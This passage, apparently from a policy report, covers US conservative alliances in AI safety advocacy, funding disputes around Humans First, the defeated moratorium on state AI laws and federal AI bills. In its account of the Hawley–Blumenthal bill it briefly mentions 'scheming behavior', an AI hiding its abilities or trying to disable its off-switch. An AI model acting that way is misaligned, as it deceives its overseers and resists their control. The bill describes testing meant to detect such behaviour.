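Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI has stayed closer to the usual concerns of AI safety. It opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and Trump's December 2025 order against those laws, and it has criticised Meta and OpenAI over harm to children. According to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, the group launched a website in March 2026 that tracks job losses in which AI played a part. Mickle reported in The New York Times article *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* that its sister organisation, Alliance for Secure AI Action, receives donations from some people with ties to effective altruism.

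A grant to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group concerned with marriage and children, is a clearer example of AI safety money going to an established organization on the right. Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) lists $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The Institute for Family Studies also signed the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration. The grant does not prove that money bought the signature, but it is relevant to whether the group counts as an independent conservative voice for the Declaration.

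In March 2026 the same research group joined the Heritage Foundation, the American Principles Project and others in a new coalition, the Alliance for Better Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the coalition planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising, but does not name the donors. The Future of Life Institute's grant to one member is no evidence that AI safety donors fund the coalition. The other members had campaigned on pornography and family policy long before they turned to AI.

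Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has explained why its name may be missing from such groups' accounts. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that right-of-centre groups benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders". In policy work, it typically advises other donors on their independent giving. This is a reasonable way to help an advocate gain a hearing, but it makes funding harder to trace through public records, because a conservative group could truthfully say that it had no grant from Coefficient Giving and still depend on donors who had taken its advice.

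Some AI safety money bypasses advocacy groups. One example is the $15 million campaign for Republican politicians reported in the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

### The letter of May 2026

Humans First made its most direct appeal to Trump a few weeks after the rebrand, in a letter that became public on 18 May 2026. The group asked him for an executive order that would require testing and government approval of "potentially dangerous" frontier systems (the most capable AI models) before release. It argued that the government should treat AI that can help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure with the same care as nuclear materials, which it strictly controls, and aircraft, which it certifies.

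The demand for approval went well beyond existing practice. Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies had already voluntarily agreed to give the government early access to their models for national-security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Under the letter's proposal, testing would be mandatory and the government could block a model's release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* noted that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

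More than 60 people signed the letter. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* counts about three dozen church leaders among them, so clergy outnumbered all the other signers combined. Bannon and Kremer gave the list most of its political influence. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Steinhauser, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The letter was therefore partly the work of professional AI safety advocates, although most headlines described the signers only as Trump's allies.

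The White House was already preparing an order on advanced AI, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May with technology executives present. He postponed the ceremony that day, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). Sacks and other opponents of the 90-day review had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

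On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version in private. It invites developers to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, instead of 90, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency will run under the order, and calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. But the order explicitly rules out the letter's main demand. A passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

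Kremer nevertheless claimed the order as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. This gives her side too much credit, because officials were considering government review before she wrote to Trump, and the order moved away from what she had asked for between her letter and the signing. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University quoted by WCBM, had doubted that the letter alone could change policy. He thought it mattered more that a coalition with money was organising in the states and could talk to church groups.

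The administration did turn to compulsion soon afterwards. Within ten days of the order, it imposed export controls on frontier models, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. It also ordered Anthropic to bar foreign citizens from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the company's latest models, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, put "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of immediate export controls now backed the review. That threat gave the government much more power over AI companies than the order's text suggests. Yet the controls restricted who could use a model and did not make its release to Americans depend on a safety test, which the letter had asked for.

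### The astroturf charge and the reply

Schachtel's article in The Dossier makes the most detailed case against Humans First. He argues that effective altruism has a problem in conservative America because its donors are Bay Area progressives and its best-known organisations have ties to the left. It therefore needed a group that did not appear to come from the movement. On his account, CAIS staff built one, recruited Allen to give it credibility on the right, and kept their own names off its website. He believes the group's real purpose is censorship, and that "safety" is a respectable name for controlling what AI systems may say. Transformer counts Schachtel among the accelerationists and identifies him as a policy adviser to the advocacy group Innovation Council Action.

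Conservative outlets kept attacking the group after the rebrand. Berrien wrote in The Daily Wire, in *Fake MAGA?*, that Humans First "poses as conservative". He pointed to organisers with left-wing backgrounds and to its use of Action Network, a digital platform marketed to progressives. In July, Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News, in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion*, that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests. Curtis (2026) repeated the accusation in Townhall the same day, in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

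In response to the accusations, Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," and said that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. CAIS wrote on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances Coefficient Giving, and that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years. She also said that CAIS had already spun out Humans First by the time she joined. Her spokesman, Chris Barron, answered the complaint about liberals at the protests by telling Axios that Trump's movement had itself grown by converting people into Republican voters.

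Schachtel is largely right about the group's origins. Two CAIS employees incorporated Humans First, CAIS lent it money, and it introduced itself as a movement of everyday people. Kremer's reply does not resolve the concern. Steinhauser recommended her at the start of 2026, around when CAIS staff were incorporating the group. In the summer, Kremer told Transformer that the group had still not repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large it was. A lender can influence a borrower, and the terms of this loan are not public.

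The link to Moskovitz is less direct than the attacks suggest. Coefficient Giving donated more than $10.5 million to CAIS between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The Dossier puts the total above $12 million. The Washington Examiner wrote that Humans First's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, but the documented transactions are grants to CAIS and a later loan from CAIS to Humans First, made about two years after the last grant Transformer counted. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders, so it is unclear whether it has any.

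A much larger figure comes from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, which says that effective altruism has spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total includes general left-of-centre causes and grant-making of all kinds, so it does not measure what the movement has spent to win over conservatives on AI.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Schachtel cites no proposal by Humans First to restrict speech, and the May letter is about bioweapons, infrastructure and financial markets. Berrien wrongly treated the group's nonpartisan description of itself as a retreat from its "America First" position. The nonpartisan version came first, and the people he named as left-wing organisers belonged to it. The New York pledge also fits badly with the idea that the group is a front for its indirect benefactors, because the pledge called for politicians to refuse money from Anthropic,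 in which Moskovitz had invested.

The July protests looked more like politically mixed local campaigns than a conservative uprising or a front for the left. Transformer's reporter attended one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched against a planned data centre. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, and hardly any of them knew more about Humans First than its name. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, learned only that day that Kremer had helped to organise the rally of 6 January. Humans First had invited existing local groups to sign up for its day of protest, so it was adding a national name to campaigns already under way. Some right-wing broadcasters acknowledged that data-centre protests in general had local support. According to Berger, in *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*, one conceded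 that "a lot of the opposition is grassroots".

### Money and belief

To judge whether an organisation's members mean what they say, it is more useful to know what they believed before the money arrived and whether they have since gone against their funders' wishes. Knowing who the funders are cannot settle the question.

Allen passes both tests. He had spent years attacking transhumanism on *War Room*, and he left the group he helped start. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reports that he was still arguing against AI in September 2026, in a debate with Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Even Schachtel allows that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI may be genuine. He writes that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This accusation is much less serious than the one in his headline, and it would apply to most political coalitions.

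Kremer's independence is harder to judge. She says that stories of chatbots manipulating children drew her in, but her prominence on the issue dates from her recruitment. In an April op-ed for The Washington Times, Kremer (2026) praised Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn for standing up to technology billionaires and insisted that her movement was not for sale. Better evidence of her independence is that her group has since spent its summer on data centres and added visa restrictions to its programme, which it would have had little reason to do if it simply followed the priorities of CAIS.

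Safety groups have also changed some people's minds. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became worried when he heard that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He then invited the leader of Alliance for Secure AI Action to an hour-long discussion at his church. Mickle reports that the discussion persuaded Grayston that the technology had a dark side, and that he spoke about it at other churches and helped to draft educational materials for religious leaders. The group, which has donors from effective altruism, helped him turn his existing worry into a campaign. He asks for "common-sense regulation", which is much less than the ban on superintelligence that many AI safety advocates want.

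## Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and the fights in Congress

Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn are the two Republicans in Congress who have mattered most to AI safety groups. Both had attacked technology companies for years over child safety, privacy and political bias before they took up advanced AI. In 2025 they opposed a ban on state AI laws, and each then proposed a national AI law.

### How the ban entered the budget bill

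Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium at a hearing in May 2025, according to WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's tax and spending package. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that hardly anyone objected until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the provision when she voted for the bill, and would have voted no if she had. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214, so her vote alone could have stopped it.

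A budget bill offered supporters of the ban a way to avoid the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate in the Senate. Tax and spending measures can pass by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so Cruz tied it to federal funding. His committee's text of 5 June 2025 linked the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States would have had to refrain from regulating AI to receive the money.

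The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this version complied. But it gave opponents a new argument, that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme and not only of the new $500 million, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes. Even senators with no interest in AI now had to consider how the measure might affect rural internet connections.

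Hawley opposed the ban early. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that Hawley was among the first lawmakers to say they had to "burn this proposal to the ground". Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who usually want less regulation of business, also rebelled.

Republicans in the states had practical reasons to join them. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, had just helped pass laws protecting children from harmful uses of AI. The Texas legislature meets every two years and had already adjourned, so it could not have responded to a federal ban until 2027. She wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the provision, although she told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain lightly regulated.

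Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors sent a letter to congressional leaders. They praised the budget bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. This made the letter hard to dismiss as an attack on Trump. By then, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had also objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

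### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Blackburn was the loudest Republican opponent. Her state, Tennessee, had a stake in the outcome because it had passed a law in 2024, at the urging of Nashville's music industry, against AI imitations of performers' voices. She argued that the Senate text would also undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy.

On the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing laws on online child safety and the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Cruz said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

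Steve Bannon at first took Blackburn's support as a sign that populists could accept the compromise. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs an advocacy group called the Article III Project, thought it was worse than the original and changed Bannon's mind. "We've got to kill it," Davis told him, according to TechYes. The two men then spent 24 hours trying to reverse the compromise, and Bannon was among those who contacted Blackburn's office in anger.

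Consumer and children's groups said the exemptions contained a loophole that would strip Tennessee of its protections for children and artists, which Blackburn had tried to save. She withdrew from the deal. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Aggregoctt's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. She also said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed national ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law.

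By the end of that day, 30 June, Blackburn was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the ban altogether, along with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins. The Senate approved it by 99 to 1 at about 4.30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

The Senate opposed the ban much less than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once he could not save it, and he acknowledged that many colleagues would have preferred not to vote on the matter.

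Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, but Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another bipartisan group that works on AI risk, told Woolf that everyone came to realise the votes were not there. A tie would have defeated the motion to strike the ban, so the 47 Democrats needed four of the 53 Republicans to join them. Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Collins made four. Cruz's claim can be true only if at least one of them, or a Democrat, would have accepted the shorter ban. Blackburn's change of mind was decisive in another way, because she was the one Republican who could have told the others that the deal protected children.

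### Who defeated the ban

AI safety groups can claim some credit for this result, but the evidence suggests that others played a larger part. On the last day, the pressure came mainly from Bannon and Davis, whom another TechYes report credits as the main drivers of the backlash. The governors made it easier for Republicans to oppose something Trump supported, and the attorneys general made the same case, speaking as the officials who would lose the power to enforce their states' laws. Parents whose children had died after harm online also appealed to the Senate. Blackburn left the deal out of concern for children, artists and conservatives, not because of catastrophic risk.

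Safety groups, including the Alliance for Secure AI, did oppose the ban in public. WPLN reported that AI safety advocates were among those, along with state and local lawmakers, who called it a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. News accounts may underrate these groups, because some of their work, such as briefing Senate staff or finding signatories for letters, leaves little public trace. But MacKenzie's own description portrays Hawley as a senator who had made up his mind before most of his colleagues, and does not suggest that ARI had to persuade him.

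Organisations on the AI ethics side took part too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, thanked Blackburn by name after the vote. In remarks on the AI Now Institute's website, Amba Kak, who helps to lead the institute, welcomed the broader coalition and the "solidarities that maybe didn't exist before". She also pointed to its limit, saying "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

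That limit matters to the argument over alliances because opponents only had to vote the same way on one night to defeat the ban. Hawley did not have to accept EPIC's views on discrimination, nor did EPIC have to accept any of Bannon's. To pass a national AI law, they would have to agree on what it said.

### Preemption after July 2025

The White House and Republican leaders kept trying to override state AI laws. In the autumn of 2025, House leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December, Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to recommend a law that would override state rules in conflict with White House policy. Hawley and Ron DeSantis criticised the order,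 The Daily Signal reports.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to sue. The courts then decide whether the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In late October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported that Colorado had become the test case and that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

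In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for broad preemption and light regulation by existing agencies. Steptoe's *White House releases national AI policy framework* explains that states would keep laws that apply whether or not AI is involved, and could still regulate fraud, child safety, consumer protection, the siting of data centres and their own use of AI. Cruz's original plan had no comparable list of exceptions. The sponsors of preemption had learned from the 2025 defeat that they needed to protect child safety laws from the start.

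Later proposals offered federal safety rules in return for preemption. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would stop states for three years from regulating AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to publish a plan that covered, among other things, whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". A safety group immediately complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

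Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the preemption clause had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Trahan nevertheless promoted it at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly that month, saying it should "just be the start". Some safety advocates would therefore rather keep strong state laws than accept a weak federal one in exchange, even if it mentions catastrophe.

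The most ambitious proposal was a bill that John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, legally requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. Senate aides and others close to the talks described these terms to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had published no text, and they disagreed about who should test the models.

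A power to block releases would be close to what Humans First asked Trump for in May, but populist conservatives were not central to these talks.

Trump was an obstacle to AI guardrails in Congress. Thune said of rules for the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

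By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). His committee could now consider it only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of a new Congress in January.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles classified work on nuclear weapons. It has no preemption clause, so state laws would remain in force.

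The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold Joe Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI. The threshold is easy to apply because developers know how much computing power they use, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. If a company found a more efficient method and trained an equally capable model with half as many operations, the act would not cover that model. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

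Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training and that determine how it behaves
- the interface or other software through which it runs
- detailed information about its design and training

These duties would apply to companies that were only preparing to train such a system, as well as to those ready to sell one. A company could not release the system as a product or publish its weights for download until it had met them. Companies that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

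The department would have to set up classified tests within 90 days of the law's enactment. Its testers would try to break a model's safeguards at least as aggressively as real attackers would. They would look for what the bill calls adverse AI incidents, including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. These incidents also include "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true abilities or trying to disable its off-switch.

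Another category is "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This gives the programme some reason to study present harms, although the text does not mention discrimination. The word "and" might mean that all three kinds of erosion must happen together, but the sponsors could easily fix this.

The bill is less strict than its fines suggest, because a developer would have to take part in testing but would not have to pass. If a company handed over everything the department requested and the testers found that its model conceals its abilities, they would send the company a report and recommend ways to contain the system. The company could still release it the next day without breaking the Act. The proposals in the Humans First letter and in the draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are stricter, because they would let the government stop a release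 on safety grounds.

Hawley and Blumenthal left decisions about stronger measures to a later Congress. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send lawmakers a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring the hardware that developers use. If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization", an unusual option for a Republican to put in a bill. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the government would learn much more about what these systems can do, which would help it write rules for them.

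The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on the legislation tracker LegisLetter, showed no further action by June 2026. Cruz, the committee's chairman, was working on his own bill.

In September 2026, the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had broken into public websites, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hawley was milder in public, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, that he was glad of it, and that he would like to "put a little more process around it".

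### Blackburn's national framework

Blackburn announced her plan in December 2025 and published a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. She told The Daily Signal that Trump had asked her to introduce the bill. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed.

Much of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has little to do with catastrophic risk. It would end Section 230, the 1996 rule that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It would declare that training AI on copyrighted works without permission is not "fair use", the exception that allows some copying without a licence. That would please songwriters in Nashville but conflicts with Trump's view that paying for every source might be "not doable", as *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act aspires to unify U.S. tech strategy* points out. The plan would also place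 a duty of care on AI developers and add new protections for children.

The clause on political bias calls for outside auditors to check AI systems for "anti-conservative bias" and other political discrimination. Auditors could do part of this work fairly, for example by asking a chatbot for one poem praising a Democrat and another praising a Republican, and checking whether it refuses either request. But some conservatives would call it bias if the chatbot correctly answered that Trump lost the 2020 election, and an auditor who agreed would be penalising accuracy. National Law Review asked who would conduct the audits, what methods they would use, and whether a change of administration could turn enforcement into a political weapon.

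Davis endorsed the draft in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. He welcomed it partly because he thought it would carry out Trump's policy of stopping state "algorithmic discrimination" mandates, which he accused of forcing AI systems to produce false outputs. He therefore supports federal audits for one kind of bias and opposes state rules on others, which helps explain why AI ethics scholars distrust the project.

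Davis' description is hard to reconcile with the preemption clauses. According to National Law Review's summary, the December plan would override state laws on how developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. It would expressly preserve laws that apply generally, including the common law, under which people sue for negligence. Steptoe likewise found Blackburn's March draft more limited than the White House plan, with separate preemption provisions in some of its titles.

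AI safety groups campaigned for the laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models that California and New York passed in 2025. Blackburn's plan is awkward for these groups because it would replace such laws with a federal duty of care. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on how strictly a federal regulator enforced the duty, and Trump would appoint the first officials to do so.

Bannon also supported the plan, six months after he had fought to save state laws. The positions are consistent if his objection in July was to a ban with nothing to replace it. Blackburn had made that objection in her statement withdrawing from the deal. She accepted preemption in principle, provided that Congress first protected the groups she cared about, so her part in the 99 to 1 vote was not a permanent commitment to state regulation.

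### What safety groups did on the bills

Hawley has had direct contact with AI safety scientists. In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about the risks of advanced AI before a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill uses AI safety terms, including "loss-of-control scenario", "scheming" and "self-replication". Its drafters had evidently read or heard AI safety arguments, but those terms had been in public use for years, and the bill's text does not show who helped write it.

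AI safety advocates' praise for the bill is easier to find than evidence that they helped with it. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the bill "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophic risks and found only a handful of small problems. The researcher was expressing personal views in the essay, which appeared almost six weeks after the senators introduced the bill. It is good evidence that people who want to halt the race to superintelligence agree with Hawley about testing, but it does not show that they worked with him.

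The same caution applies to ARI and the AI Policy Network. Their staff spoke knowledgeably to Woolf about Hawley's position and the night of the vote, but following Congress is their job. Their accounts show that they watched the moratorium fight closely and were on the winning side, but don't show that either group drafted any part of the evaluation bill or persuaded Hawley.

The first supporters of Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI plan were Davis and Bannon, who gave the two endorsements in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By April 2026 the Authors Guild, which represents writers, had welcomed the draft. Davis listed its beneficiaries as children, conservatives, communities and creators. Blackburn's clearest link with an AI safety organisation is the Future of Life Institute's announcement that she would speak at its assembly in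 September. That was cooperation on a public event, but it came nine months after she presented her plan and is no sign that the institute shaped it.

For critics of these alliances, the distinction affects how much responsibility safety groups bear. If the groups had written Blackburn's framework, they would be responsible for its audits of "anti-conservative bias". On the public evidence, they have shared a platform with her and support some of her aims. They are more closely tied, at least by argument, to Hawley's bill, which contains neither political audits nor preemption.

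### The senators' offices after the 2026 election

Hawley's term as a senator for Missouri runs until January 2031. His bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, as all unpassed bills do, but he and Blumenthal can introduce it again.

Blackburn is still a senator for Tennessee and is also its governor-elect. She won in November with 45.5 per cent of the vote to 43 per cent for the Democrat Jerri Green, according to *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026). *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* (Motycka) reports that she will probably resign her seat moments before her inauguration on 16 January. Either she or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint a successor to serve until the November 2028 election, depending on exactly when she steps down.

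Blackburn's framework will then need a new sponsor. The talks with Thune and Cruz may also need a new Democrat, because Klobuchar won the governorship of Minnesota the same day. As governor, Blackburn will decide whether to sign Tennessee's next AI laws, which gives her a new reason to care how much power Congress leaves to the states.

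## Why safety advocates seek allies on the right

Hawley and Blackburn could help AI safety groups because their party held the presidency and both houses of Congress from January 2025. Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who spoke about AI risk at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, complained that most AI safety advocates leaned left and were ignoring possible allies in government. He admitted that pro-AI investors had influence in the White House, but he thought many Republicans in Congress and the administration were seriously worried about AI.

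An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should EAs be more welcoming to thoughtful and aligned Republicans?*, makes the same argument without mentioning Trump. Republicans will probably run about half of all future administrations. If every effective altruist in politics is a Democrat or a non-partisan official, the movement's ideas will not easily reach those administrations.

*Support Your Local Collaborator*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the most successful movements keep both a liberal and a conservative branch, even if one is much smaller, and approach the government of the day through whichever branch suits it. Its examples are the Liberal Gun Club and the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation. Neither controls its party, but each can get meetings with policymakers who would refuse to see the other side. This works only if the larger branch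 does not expel the smaller one.

Some advocates had already tried this with conservative policymakers. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes meetings in which they first helped policymakers to "feel the AGI", meaning to grasp what AI as capable as people would change, and then discussed specific measures. (Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals compatible with human interests.) The policymakers reportedly began to suggest measures themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute and preparations at the Pentagon. This is the advocates' own account, and the suggestions did not commit the policymakers to act.

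### The votes needed in the Senate

The Senate of 2025–26 had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting two independents who sat with the Democrats. The Democrats needed four Republicans to reach the 51 votes required to strike a clause from a budget bill, thirteen to reach the 60 required to end debate on an ordinary bill before it could pass, and twenty to reach the 67 required to override a presidential veto.

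Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill, which needs fewer votes than an ordinary bill. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that budget bills are also so large that members of the governing party vote for them. Democrats could have blocked an ordinary bill on their own, since that takes only 41 senators. Opponents of the moratorium therefore needed support from the right in 2025 because Republicans had chosen the budget procedure.

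The November 2026 election changed these numbers. Democrats and their two independent allies will have 56 seats from January 2027, and Republicans 44.

| Aim | Votes needed | Republicans needed, 2025–26 | Republicans needed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a clause from a budget bill | 51 | 4 | none |
| End debate on an ordinary bill | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 20 | 11 |

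The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that the Democrats stay united. If they do not, they can lose five of their own members and still win a simple majority.

Democrats will therefore be able to block another moratorium on their own, and they will need only four Republicans to bring a new bill to a final vote. In 2025 they needed that many just to remove a clause. Democrats will also control the committees. In the old Senate, even thirteen willing Republicans might not have been enough, because Ted Cruz decided whether his committee took up a bill such as Hawley's.

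The veto is a harder problem. Trump has rejected new federal rules, so advocates cannot count on his signature, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House. Using an estimate of 259 Democratic seats, Stevenson (2026) concluded in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that 31 House Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Later counts gave the Democrats at least 260 seats, which lowers that number to 30 or fewer.

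Winning over eleven Republican senators may be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that few senators are near the ideological centre, so a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. Such a bill would differ noticeably from what Democrats first wanted. For AI safety groups, that could well mean accepting preemption.

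*FOUR REPUBLICAN VOTES TO GET THINGS DONE* (Crawford, 2026) identifies Hawley, Jim Banks of Indiana, Bernie Moreno of Ohio and Eric Schmitt of Missouri as the Republicans most likely to cross party lines on technology and corporate power. None of them is a moderate. Banks has worked on AI legislation with Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat from Massachusetts, and Schmitt has worked with Democrats on the Pentagon's AI contracts. Miller chose to give his talk at a conference where Hawley, Banks and Schmitt also spoke. They may not have heard him, but the conference attracted the senators whose votes may matter most.

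Democrats could reduce their need for Republican votes by abolishing the 60-vote rule, but this looks unlikely. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, reports that Schumer remained Democratic leader on 1 December, defeating a challenger who wanted to abolish the rule, and that he has not committed to keeping or abolishing it. Even without the rule, Trump could veto the bill.

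### An issue that belongs to one party

A second argument is that it is risky for voters and politicians to associate AI safety with one side. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* observes that "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing, and that AI safety was already starting to look like a left-wing cause. The essay calls this dangerous while Republicans hold power, and adds that their support will matter a great deal even if they lose the next election. It says advocates should keep quiet about their other political opinions, however strongly they hold them.

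The makeup of the new Senate supports the essay's prediction, since Democrats had one of their best results in decades and still cannot pass an ordinary law alone. Stevenson's health care examples also support it, showing that one party can pass a major law alone, but only with a majority it rarely has. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in the Senate in 2009 with all 60 votes in their coalition. Bill Clinton's health plan never reached a final vote, although his party controlled Congress, while smaller bipartisan health bills passed later.

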